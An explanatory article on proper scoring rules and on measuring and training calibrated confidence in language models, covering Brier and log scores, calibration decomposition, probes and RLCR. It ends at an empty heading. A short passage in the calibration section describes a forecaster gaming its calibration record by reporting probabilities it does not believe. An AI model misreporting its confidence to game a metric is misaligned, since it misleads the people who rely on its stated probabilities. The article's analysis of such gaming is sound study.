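# Eliciting and interpreting probability forecasts from language models with proper scoring rules

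## What a proper scoring rule is, and what it assumes about the forecaster

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that will either happen or not, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a company defaults this year. A scoring rule is a formula that calculates a score from the forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if no other report gives forecasters a better expected score than the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. Meteorologists, statisticians and psychologists developed most of the theory between 1950 and 1990, with human forecasters in mind. Researchers now apply the same rules to language models, which are programs that learn to continue text from large amounts of it and will produce a percentage for almost any event when asked.

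A model's stated probability, or report, is the number it writes in answer to a question. Elicitation is any procedure for getting such a number from a forecaster. It is natural to assume that a person's report reflects a degree of belief, but whether a language model's does is disputed. It therefore matters which parts of the theory require a forecaster with beliefs and which require only reports and outcomes.

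### The Brier score and the log score

The best-known rule came out of a long controversy over how to mark weather forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that a forecaster under a bad marking scheme may find it easier to analyse the scheme than the weather, and may then forecast something other than what they expect. He proposed to mark probabilities by their squared error. Write $q$ for the stated probability and $y$ for the outcome, with $y=1$ if the event happens and $y=0$ if it does not. The Brier score is

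$$(q-y)^2,$$

so that 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible mark, and lower is better. (Brier himself added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, which doubles every figure. His 1950 scores run from 0 to 2.)

Suppose the forecaster holds probability $p$. The score they should expect from reporting $q$ is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

Both sides expand to $p-2pq+q^2$. The term $p(1-p)$ does not depend on the report, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a score of 0.21. Reporting 90% instead raises the expected score to $0.04+0.21=0.25$.

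Many penalties that look just as reasonable are not proper. Under absolute error, $|q-y|$, the expected penalty is $p(1-q)+(1-p)q=p+(1-2p)q$, which is linear in $q$, so it is always minimized by reporting 0 or 1. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) set the general case as an exercise, which is to show that a forecaster under absolute error does best to report 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives a stranger consequence. One ball is drawn at random from an urn holding a red, a green and a blue ball. A person who gives each colour a probability of one third has a total absolute error of 4/3 whichever ball is drawn. A person who gives each colour a probability of zero, which amounts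 to denying that any ball will be drawn, has a total error of only 1.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened: $\ln q$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-q)$ if it does not. It is never above zero, and higher is better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a technical report whose journal version of 2007 is a standard reference on the subject, trace it to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. The expected score for someone who holds $p$ is $p\ln q+(1-p)\ln(1-q)$, and its derivative with respect to the report is

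$$\frac{p}{q}-\frac{1-p}{1-q}=\frac{p-q}{q(1-q)}.$$

This is positive when $q$ is below $p$ and negative when $q$ is above it, so the expected score peaks only at the honest report, $q = p$. The forecaster who believes the probability is 70% has an expected score of about −0.61 when reporting 70% and about −0.76 when reporting 90%.

The Brier and log scores diverge near certainty. If the same forecaster raises their reported probability from 99% to 99.9%, the expected Brier score worsens only from 0.294 to 0.299, while the expected log score falls from −1.39 to −2.07. At 100%, the expected log score is minus infinity, because the forecaster has ruled out an outcome they believe has a 30% chance. This causes trouble in practice because language models sometimes write "0%" or "100%". A single such report that turns out wrong makes the average log score minus infinity, however many questions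 are included, so anyone using the log score has to decide beforehand how to handle these reports.

### Proper rules and convex curves

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules. L. J. Savage described the whole family in 1971, extending John McCarthy's 1956 work, and Gneiting and Raftery later gave the result a rigorous and more general form.

Let higher scores be better (the Brier score then needs a minus sign), and let $S(q,1)$ and $S(q,0)$ be the scores that a report $q$ earns when the event does and does not happen. For a fixed report, the expected score of a forecaster with belief $p$ is $pS(q,1)+(1-p)S(q,0)$, which is a straight line in $p$. Let $G(p)$ be the expected score of a forecaster who believes $p$ and reports it. If the rule is proper, the line for report $q$ touches the curve $G$ at $p=q$ and never rises above it. So $G$ is the upper edge of a collection of straight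 lines and can only bend upwards, which means it is convex.

The construction also runs the other way. Draw any convex curve $G$ on the interval from 0 to 1 and take its tangent at the reported value $q$. If the event happens, pay the forecaster the height of that tangent at the right-hand end of the interval. If it does not, pay the height at the left-hand end:

$$S(q,1)=G(q)+(1-q)G'(q),\qquad S(q,0)=G(q)-qG'(q).$$

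A tangent to a convex curve never passes above the curve, so no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. For the curve $G(p)=-p(1-p)$, which has slope $2p-1$, the two formulas give $-(1-q)^2$ and $-q^2$, the Brier score with its sign reversed. The curve $G(p)=p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ gives the log score. For both curves, the vertical gap between curve and tangent is the expected score lost by misreporting. For the Brier score this gap is $(p-q)^2$, as in the direct proof.

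A scoring rule is strictly proper only if its curve $G$ has no straight stretches. Plain accuracy, which counts whether the answer the forecaster rated more likely came true, corresponds to $G(p)=\max(p,1-p)$, two straight pieces that meet at one half. Gneiting and Raftery therefore class it as proper but not strictly proper. It gives a forecaster no reason to prefer one probability to another on the same side of one half, so someone who believes 70% loses nothing by reporting 51% or 99%. Accuracy is the usual score for language models on tests with right and wrong answers.

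### The Brier score as an average cost of decisions

Savage's theorem doesn't specify which curve to use, and the choice matters because two strictly proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, linked each proper rule to a set of practical decisions someone might base on the forecast.

Levinstein's step-by-step account of the theorem starts with Alice deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 1 unit with the umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, she loses 2 with the umbrella and nothing without it. Leaving it at home therefore loses her 3 more units in rain, and taking it loses her 2 more in dry weather. If $p$ is her probability of rain, she should take the umbrella when $3p>2(1-p)$. This simplifies to $p>0.4$, so the decision depends only on whether her forecast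 is above or below 0.4.

Any choice between acting and not acting can be put in the same form by scaling the losses so that a false alarm (acting when the event does not happen) has a loss of $c$ and a miss (not acting when it does) has a loss of $1-c$. If the event has probability $p$, the expected loss is $(1-p)c$ from acting and $p(1-c)$ from not acting. Acting has the smaller expected loss exactly when $p>c$, so $c$ is also the decision threshold, the probability above which the decision maker prefers to act. For Alice, the threshold is 0.4.

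Now let the decision maker act on a stated probability $q$, and average the cost over all thresholds from 0 to 1, giving each the same weight. If the event happens, the forecast does harm at the thresholds above $q$, where the decision maker did not act and pays $1-c$:

$$\int_q^1(1-c)\,dc=\tfrac12(1-q)^2.$$

If the event does not happen, the harm comes at the thresholds below $q$, where the decision maker acted and pays $c$:

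$$\int_0^q c\,dc=\tfrac12q^2.$$

Each result is half the Brier score for that outcome, so the Brier score is twice the average loss from acting on the forecast when nobody knows the threshold in advance and all thresholds are equally likely. Levinstein describes a bet that fits this case, in which a ticket pays two dollars if the event happens and its price is drawn at random between zero and two dollars. Compared with the best choice in hindsight, someone who buys whenever the price is below twice their stated probability will lose, on average, exactly their Brier score in dollars.

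Other weights on the thresholds give other rules. With weight $1/(c(1-c))$, the first integral becomes $\int_q^1 dc/c=-\ln q$ and the second becomes $-\ln(1-q)$, which is the log score with its sign reversed. That weight grows without bound towards 0 and 1, so the log score suits someone who expects their important decisions to depend on the difference between 1% and 0.01%, as a decision about fire insurance might. Levinstein finds the fit imperfect even there, since nobody lives differently at one in a million and at one in ten million. Putting all the weight at one threshold gives a rule that *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes as proper but not strictly proper, because it gives the same score to any two forecasts on the same side of the threshold. Even so, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) remarks that practitioners often train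 with the log score and then choose between the finished models by a measure at one fixed threshold. In medicine, the sensible thresholds for a given treatment may cover only part of the range, and *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes weighting them to match.

These integrals measure the loss to someone who takes the stated probability at face value and acts on it. They don't depend on how the forecaster itself acts, so average Brier scores could not reveal that a language model which states 70% and scores well still chooses between actions as if the probability were 40%.

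### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

A set of forecasts is calibrated if events given 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. It discriminates if it gives different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not. People often confuse these two properties with the score itself. For example, a lower Brier score does not in general mean better calibrated predictions, although GreaterWrong's wiki page *Scoring Rules* says it does.

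The identity that proved the Brier score proper also shows why. Sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Let group $k$ contain $n_k$ of the $N$ forecasts, all at $q_k$, and let the events in it happen with frequency $o_k$. Put $o_k$ in the place of $p$, and the average Brier score within the group is $(q_k-o_k)^2+o_k(1-o_k)$. Let $\bar o$ be the base rate, the frequency of the event over all $N$ questions. The average of $o_k(1-o_k)$ over all forecasts equals $\bar o(1-\bar o)$ minus the average squared distance of the group frequencies from the base rate. The whole score therefore splits as

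$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_k n_k(q_k-o_k)^2-\frac1N\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar o)^2+\bar o(1-\bar o).$$

The first sum is the calibration error. The second sum measures discrimination (called resolution in the older literature) and is subtracted because discrimination improves the score. The last term is the uncertainty of the questions themselves, which no forecaster can change.

Suppose two forecasters answer the same 100 questions, 30 of which resolve yes. The first says 30% every time. The second says 90% on 25 questions, 20 of which resolve yes, and 10% on the other 75, 10 of which resolve yes.

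| | Always 30% | 90% on 25, 10% on 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.0033 |
| Discrimination (subtracted) | 0 | 0.0833 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.05 |

The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts give no information about any particular question. The other forecaster is far more useful, despite being overconfident in both groups (80% of the "90%" events happened, and 13% of the "10%" events). Brier wrote in 1950 that a good match between forecasts and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, because their usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim as making forecasts as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated.

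The last row of the table shows expected calibration error (ECE), perhaps the measure reported most often in papers on language models. ECE is the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency over groups of similar forecasts. Here it is $0.25\times0.10+0.75\times0.033=0.05$ for the informative forecaster and zero for the one who repeats the base rate, so it wrongly ranks the second forecaster higher. A developer who tuned a model for ECE alone could succeed by making it give the base rate every time.

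A forecaster can also improve its calibration record by a cruder manipulation, which is to report probabilities it doesn't believe. Suppose it has said 70% on ten questions and six resolved yes, a gap of ten percentage points. It then gets four more questions that it is sure will resolve yes. If it reports 70% on these as well, ten of the fourteen resolve yes, or 71%, and the gap almost disappears. The Brier score penalizes each of the four dishonest reports by 0.09, whereas an honest report of 100% would have incurred no penalty. ECE is still worth reporting beside a proper score because it gives some information about where the errors lie, but it is close to worthless as a target on its own.

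The base-rate term matters when comparing scores across different sets of questions. If only 5% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster with no skill who says 5% every time scores 0.0475, much better than the 0.13 of the informative forecaster above. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only on the same set of situations. The usual fix is a skill score, which divides the improvement over a reference forecast by the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are in general improper even when the underlying score is proper, though for the Brier skill score the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

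### The rule as a measure, a promise and a training signal

Gneiting and Raftery distinguish three uses of a scoring rule: evaluating forecasts after the event, eliciting honest forecasts beforehand, and estimation, where a statistician fits a model by choosing the settings with the best average score. All three apply to language models. A researcher can score the model's answers once the outcomes are known, describe the rule in a prompt and ask the model to score well, or use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favour outputs with higher rewards. The theorem about honesty applies differently to each use because it rests on assumptions about the forecaster.

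Levinstein is unusually explicit about what he assumes of the forecaster. His agent has a single, coherent probability for each proposition and maximises expected utility. The events do not depend on what the agent does or believes, and the agent does not value holding one belief over another. For the agent to report honestly, its utility must also rise in proportion to the score, and it must want nothing else that the report could bring about. Risk aversion or a stake in the outcome breaks these conditions. Human forecasters roughly satisfy the assumptions, and experimenters can pay them to do so more closely. For a language model, the most doubtful assumption is the first, that it has a probability to report.

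Scoring forecasts after the event requires no assumptions about what the forecaster was thinking. The arithmetic is the same whether the probabilities come from a person, a language model or a printed table of historical frequencies. In the exercise in *Proper Scoring Rules*, if Alice's probability for a repeated event is the true one and Babur's is not, Alice will have the better score in the long run under any strictly proper rule. A good score shows that the probabilities carried information about the events, but it is not evidence that a model held them as beliefs, since the printed table can earn a good score too.

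It can take many questions to tell from scores which of two forecasters is better. Suppose the questions are independent and each has a true probability of 70%. If one forecaster says 70% and another says 90%, their expected scores differ by 0.04 per question, and it takes about 84 questions for that difference to reach two standard errors. If the second forecaster says 75% instead, the expected difference shrinks to 0.0025 and the number of questions rises to about 1,340. Expected proper scores change little near the true probability, so small tests separate only forecasters who differ a good deal. Schervish adds that finding out who forecast better in the past is a different task from deciding who will forecast better in the future, and that a method suited to one may not suit the other. Vendors replace language models every few months, and prospective users usually care about the second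 task.

Winkler argued that a payoff for probability assessors cannot both keep them honest and evaluate them unless it is logarithmic, because the assessor and the user of the forecasts face different situations. The log score is special at least in that adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities a forecaster gave to what happened, and a Bayesian evaluator would compare two forecasters by those products. The Brier score can still be fit for evaluation despite this conflict, but propriety alone does not determine which rule an evaluator should use.

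Describing the rule in a prompt most resembles the situation in the theorem, but the theorem guarantees least in this case. The sentence "your answer will be marked by the Brier score" gives the model no reward and doesn't change its parameters. It only adds words to the text from which the model produces its answer. If the model has a probability to report, understands the rule, and is disposed to pursue a goal that a prompt sets, then the rule gives it no reason to report a different number. Each of those conditions is an empirical claim about a particular model. The stated probability might also improve for reasons unrelated to incentives. For instance, mentioning a scoring rule might lead the model to imitate careful forecasters in its training text. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to vary the rule and include improper ones. Under absolute error, a model that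 responded to the incentive as an ideal agent would should move its answers to 0% or 100%. If its answers don't move, the description of the rule probably wasn't working as an incentive.

Brier expected weather forecasters to learn from their scores. He wrote that a little experience would convince a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones that he was fooling nobody but himself. Training has a comparable effect on a language model, and the mathematics again requires no assumption about what the model wants. Suppose a model gives the same report $q$ to all the questions it cannot tell apart, and a fraction $o$ of them happen. By the same identity as before, their average Brier score is $(q-o)^2+o(1-o)$, so adjustments to $q$ that improve the average score move it towards $o$. In the example of the 100 questions, a model that can distinguish the 25 from the 75 would move to 80% for the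 25 and 13% for the 75, and its score would go from 0.13 to 0.127. A model that cannot distinguish them would settle on 30% for all 100 and stay at 0.21.

Under a strictly proper reward, a model does best by reporting calibrated probabilities, given the distinctions it can draw between cases, and it does better still if it learns to draw better ones. Gneiting and Raftery state the corresponding result for estimation: as data accumulate, the parameter values with the best average score approach the true values, provided the true values are among the candidates. Ordinary maximum likelihood is the special case that uses the log score. Language models' basic training also uses the log score, since it rewards the probability they give to the next piece of text. But this training makes for good probabilities about what people write about an election, which are not the same as probabilities about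 who wins it.

None of this ensures that training reaches the optimum, or that calibration learned on one kind of question carries over to another. The proof also covers only a reward that consists of the score. If the reward also depends on whether the answer is correct, the combined reward needs its own proof. Even at the optimum, training has adjusted only the probability the model states. Finding out whether the same probability governs the bets it accepts, the tasks it declines and its answers to related questions requires examining those behaviors directly.

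## Asking a model how sure it is

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it picks the next one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. Researchers can get a probability for an answer in three ways. They can read the probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens (token confidence), ask the model to write a probability (stated probability, or verbal confidence), or ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears (sampled confidence).

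### Three numbers for one answer

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives a probability of 45% to the one-word reply "Canberra", 35% to longer replies such as "The capital is Canberra", and 20% to replies that name Sydney. Its token confidence in "Canberra" is 45%. A researcher who draws 50 replies and groups them by meaning will find about 40 for Canberra, a sampled confidence of 80%. If asked how sure it is, the model might write "99%". The first number is the probability of one string, the second is the probability that the model will give a particular answer, however it is worded, and the third is text the model produced in reply to a further question, so the three don't contradict each other. Only the 99% is worded as a claim about Canberra, but any of the three could be calibrated, and the Brier score applies to all of them.

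*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that token probabilities mix uncertainty about a claim with uncertainty about how to phrase it. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because each answer is a single letter, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from exams. Grouping sampled answers by meaning also deals with paraphrase, but it fails when a question has several right answers. For example, one of the paper's test questions asks for any prime number below 208. A model that chose evenly among the 46 possible answers would always be right, but its sampled confidence in each answer would be only about 2%.

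Sampling also adds noise. If the model gives an answer 70% of the time, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of 14 percentage points, which adds 0.021 to the expected Brier score. With 50 samples, the noise adds 0.004. Verbal reports tend to be round numbers, but rounding to the nearest ten points adds at most 0.0025. Giving the same round number for nearly every question adds far more.

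### What pre-training rewards

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token of existing text. For a text with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$ the training loss is

$$-\sum_i \ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

the log score with its sign reversed, added up over the tokens. The log score is strictly proper, so the model does best by giving each token the frequency with which it follows such a passage. The event in question, however, is the appearance of the token. After "Will the government fall this year? Answer:", the probability of "Yes" is a forecast of what the writer put next. If most people who write such pages are opponents of the government and 90% of them answer "Yes", then 90% is the best report, and the loss penalizes a model that gives "Yes" the government's true 20% chance of falling.

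The same gap can appear with settled facts. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a question about the surname of a rock singer named Elvis, the son of an actor. GPT-4 chose "Presley", but the answer is Perkins. "Presley" is presumably far more likely than "Perkins" to follow "Elvis" in ordinary text.

On most factual questions, people write down the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, so good probabilities of text can also be good probabilities of truth. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, counting every phrasing, and on such questions this answer is right 60% of the time. Shifting ten percentage points from all phrasings of that answer to other answers would cut the part of the loss that depends on the choice of answer from 0.696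 to 0.673. Training should find so simple an improvement. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They support the other steps, including the claim that training finds such adjustments, with weaker theorems and experiments.

This mechanism requires the model to have information about where its reply is heading before it begins, because it has to change its first token to shift probability away from an answer. That is plausible for a question about the capital of France and much less so for a long calculation. In more than 650 experiments, with 50 sampled replies to each question, nearly all the pre-trained models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. On mathematics, the same models became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning first. Their most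 common answer was almost always right, but it made up only a weak plurality of the samples.

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. The classifiers used the model's internal activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output) from before it began to answer. Across five small Qwen2.5 models, the classifiers became informative on average about 7% of the way through the network's layers for factual questions and about 28% of the way through for multi-step reasoning.

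### The studies of 2022 and 2023

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested token confidence in Anthropic models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities for the letters closely matched how often those letters were correct. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, and the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely even after five examples.

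They also showed the model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true, and measured the probability it assigned to "True". Without examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. Adding examples improved calibration, and showing the model several of its own alternative answers helped it judge short answers.

Good calibration of this sort often did not survive the next stage of training. After pre-training, developers usually adjust a model towards replies that human raters prefer. Consider a question with two possible replies, where raters prefer the first with probability $p$ and the model gives it with probability $q$. If the model earns 1 for the preferred reply and 0 for the other, its expected reward is

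$$pq+(1-p)(1-q).$$

The expected reward in preference training is one minus the expected absolute error, an improper scoring rule that pushes reports to 0 or 1. Preference training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the extremes, although developers commonly add a penalty for moving far from the pre-trained model.

OpenAI found that GPT-4's token confidence on part of MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, was highly calibrated before post-training and much less so afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same in their own preference-trained models and found that raising the sampling temperature to 2.5 largely corrected it on three tests. This divides the log-odds between any two options by 2.5, so 99% on a two-way choice becomes 86%. Evidently the training had exaggerated the models' preferences among answers without scrambling their order. Token confidence was still useful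 in some models of that time. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave a probability of about 96%, while GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of such answers.

Lin and colleagues taught the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence in words, using 21 kinds of arithmetic task. They fine-tuned it to follow each of its own answers with the percentage of problems of that type it had answered correctly. The training set had about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. On unfamiliar questions with several right answers, the stated probabilities had a better Brier score (0.220) than token confidence (0.374) or a constant fitted to the training set (0.341). On multiplication and division, they scored 0.155, no better than the constant (0.153) and worse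 than token confidence (0.104).

The model's skill at stating its confidence carried over only partly to new problems, and Lin and colleagues suspected that it would write a percentage only if that exact number had appeared in training. Meaningless names worked slightly better as confidence labels than words such as "lowest", so the model seems to have got little help from the words' ordinary meanings. They wrote that reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule as the reward would have been more principled, and later researchers used that method.

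Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that preference-trained chat models could state usable probabilities without being trained to do so. They asked five models 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science questions and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. They compared the stated probabilities with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. The table gives their results for GPT-4. They computed the Brier scores after a one-parameter correction for general over- or underconfidence, so differences between the scores mostly reflect discrimination and accuracy.

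| GPT-4 | ECE: trivia | ECE: science | ECE: TruthfulQA | Brier: trivia | Brier: science | Brier: TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled confidence | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 | 0.077 | 0.186 | 0.362 |
| Stated, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 | 0.084 | 0.165 | 0.227 |
| Stated, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 | 0.081 | 0.185 | 0.245 |

Tian and colleagues concluded that stated probabilities are typically better calibrated than sampled ones, often halving the expected calibration error. The calibration errors support this, but the Brier scores are less favourable. Stated probabilities scored much better than sampled ones on TruthfulQA, slightly better or no better on science, and worse on trivia. Asking for four guesses instead of one cut the calibration error on science by almost three quarters but worsened the corrected Brier score. The prompts may have changed the answers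 as well as the model's confidence in them. For Claude 1, stated probabilities had the worse corrected Brier score on both trivia and science.

The wording of the request greatly affected calibration. With GPT-3.5 on the science questions, the calibration error was 0.065 when the prompt asked for four guesses with their probabilities, 0.234 when it asked for one guess with its probability, and 0.340 when a second message asked for the probability after the model had answered. Stated probabilities that depend this much on phrasing are hard to treat as measurements of a fixed quantity inside the model.

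### What holds for recent models

Nakkiran and colleagues confirm in a wider range of open models that preference training harms calibration. They compared three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The pre-trained version and a version fine-tuned on example replies with the log score were both fairly well calibrated. A version also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies was badly miscalibrated.

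Most recent measurements of large commercial models use verbal confidence, which needs no access to token probabilities. These models also reason at length before they answer, and the answer has usually appeared in the reasoning already, so the probability of the answer token would reveal little about the model's confidence.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished four-option questions on spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and says 25% each time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367.

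A Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so Gemini 3.1 Pro and a human tester could get nearly the same score (the human's was 0.105) in different ways. Gemini got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had reported 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, and its actual reports improved on that by 28%. The human got 70.5% right, for which a constant report would score 0.208, and improved on that by about half. (The human's accuracies in the four categories average only 66%, which doesn't match the overall figure but would make the improvement larger.) The human therefore knew fewer of the answers but was better at telling which ones they knew, though one volunteer with a minute per question and an internet connection is a weak standard of comparison.

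Not all models are overconfident any more, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. On the unknowable questions, the better models mostly wrote 25%, although they guessed right far more often than that. The answer format described 25 as the level of random guessing, so the models may have been following the instructions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues raise this possibility about stated probabilities in general.

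Other recent models are still plainly overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions that required them to find evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence between 90% and 100% for almost every answer. In the easier condition, its confidence averaged 98.5% over 123 such answers, and 83% of them were right. Stating 83% each time would have improved its Brier score on those answers by 0.024. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in that condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

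Calibration also depends on the task, so a good record for "certain" answers on one kind of question doesn't justify trusting them on another. On a test of proofs with five confidence levels, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2's error was 0.008 at the top level but reached 0.5 elsewhere on the scale.

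Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models are better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* reports the same pattern within a generation, though a newer small model can do worse than an older one. More reasoning also seems to help, although Tian and colleagues found no benefit from it in 2023. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. Some of GPT-5's gain may come from better answers rather than better estimates of when it is wrong.

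The claim that has held up worst is that you can find out how sure a model is just by asking it. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), five models stated probabilities that averaged 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token confidence on the same questions. Rephrasing the request did not change the direction of either gap in any model. But Ghosh and colleagues found that scores from slightly different prompts barely correlated. Both results can be true, even of a single model, if its general level of confidence is stable and the small differences in confidence between questions are mostly noise. The scores would then be little help in deciding which answers to check.

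Ghosh and colleagues also found that, in the Qwen models, verbal confidence had a lower ECE than sampled confidence because it stayed near the base rate, but sampled confidence had about twice the discrimination. The Brier scores had suggested the same pattern for GPT-4. For models of the Qwen models' size, then, sampling looks like the better way to find doubtful answers, though it requires running the model many times. Whether that holds for the largest models is an open question, as is whether they state better probabilities when told in the prompt that they will be scored by squared error.

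### Probes and stated confidence

A model's activations might contain information about its errors that its stated probability doesn't reflect. Researchers look for this information by training a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict some property, such as whether the answer is right. They usually report the probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

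In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave four open models of three to eight billion parameters chains of arithmetic in which each step builds on the last, and replaced one of the model's earlier results with a wrong number. They tested one of the models both with and without extended reasoning. In every case, a probe could tell corrupted contexts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. Without extended reasoning, none of the four models ever hedged in its replies. The researchers also report that, when made to state a confidence, the models gave one of two values with indistinguishable error rates, but they give no figures for this.

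The title overstates the result. The same probes did no better than chance at predicting whether the planted error would spoil the final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. However, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the uncorrupted problems, so there were few cases in which the planted error could have done the damage. Even the detection of corruption may owe less to the models than it seems. When Goel and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole prompt, the probe already reached about 0.91 at the embedding layer, where the numbers for each token do not yet depend on any other token. A classifier can therefore spot most corrupted prompts from the words and digits in them. The later layers do add some information, since probes there scored above 0.91 even on kinds of error absent from their training.

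Probes for correctness give better evidence of a gap. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites measurements by Cacioli on models of three to nine billion parameters. These models stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Probes on the same questions reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8, while the models' stated confidence scored close to chance.

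One reply is that the probe has an unfair advantage, because it is trained on thousands of answers labeled right or wrong and the model was never given those labels. If the activations encode only a question's topic and length, a probe can still learn from the labels that the model fails on long multiplications, and so predict the model's errors quite well. The information about where the model fails would then be in the probe, and the model would have none to report.

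Kadavath and colleagues trained a model, with an extra output, to predict whether it could answer a question. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia like that in its training, but only 0.606 on story completion. Its Brier score on story completion was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 one gets by always saying 50%. Adding story completion and two other tasks to the training lowered that Brier score to 0.108, so much of the predictor's skill evidently came from training on labels for each task. They also compared two models of similar ability with different training data, to test whether the predictor had learned anything about the particular model or only which questions are hard for any model. Each model predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's, so some of the signal was specific to the model.

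The reply is weaker against a probe trained without correct answers. Ghosh and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether the model's own samples would disagree. The labels came from the model's behaviour rather than from facts about the world, so the classifiers' success suggests that the activations hold information about how settled the answer is. The reply also doesn't make the model's stated percentages more useful. However much a probe's success depends on its labels, rescaling near-identical percentages can't restore an ordering that isn't there.

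A model may not use the information that a probe finds. When Goel and colleagues had the models recompute the corrupted step, their probes flagged 32% to 39% of the problems instead of nearly all of them, but accuracy did not improve in proportion. They therefore claim only that the information can be decoded, not that it affects what the model writes. To show that it does, an experimenter would have to alter the activations directly and see whether the answer or the stated confidence changed.

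## Training a model with a Brier-score reward

Developers usually train a model to reason by giving it problems with checkable answers and rewarding each attempt with 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected reward of $p$. Writing "I don't know" gets 0, so even a guess with a 2% chance of being right has a higher expected reward. The confidence that the model states beside its answer doesn't affect the reward, so the model can write "100%" every time without lowering its reward.

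Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier score to this reward and call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, comments on what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence $q$. Write $c=1$ if the answer is right and $c=0$ if it is wrong. The reward is

$$c-(q-c)^2.$$

At a stated confidence of 90%, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 10%, it is 0.19 for a right answer and −0.01 for a wrong one.

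### Why the likeliest answer wins

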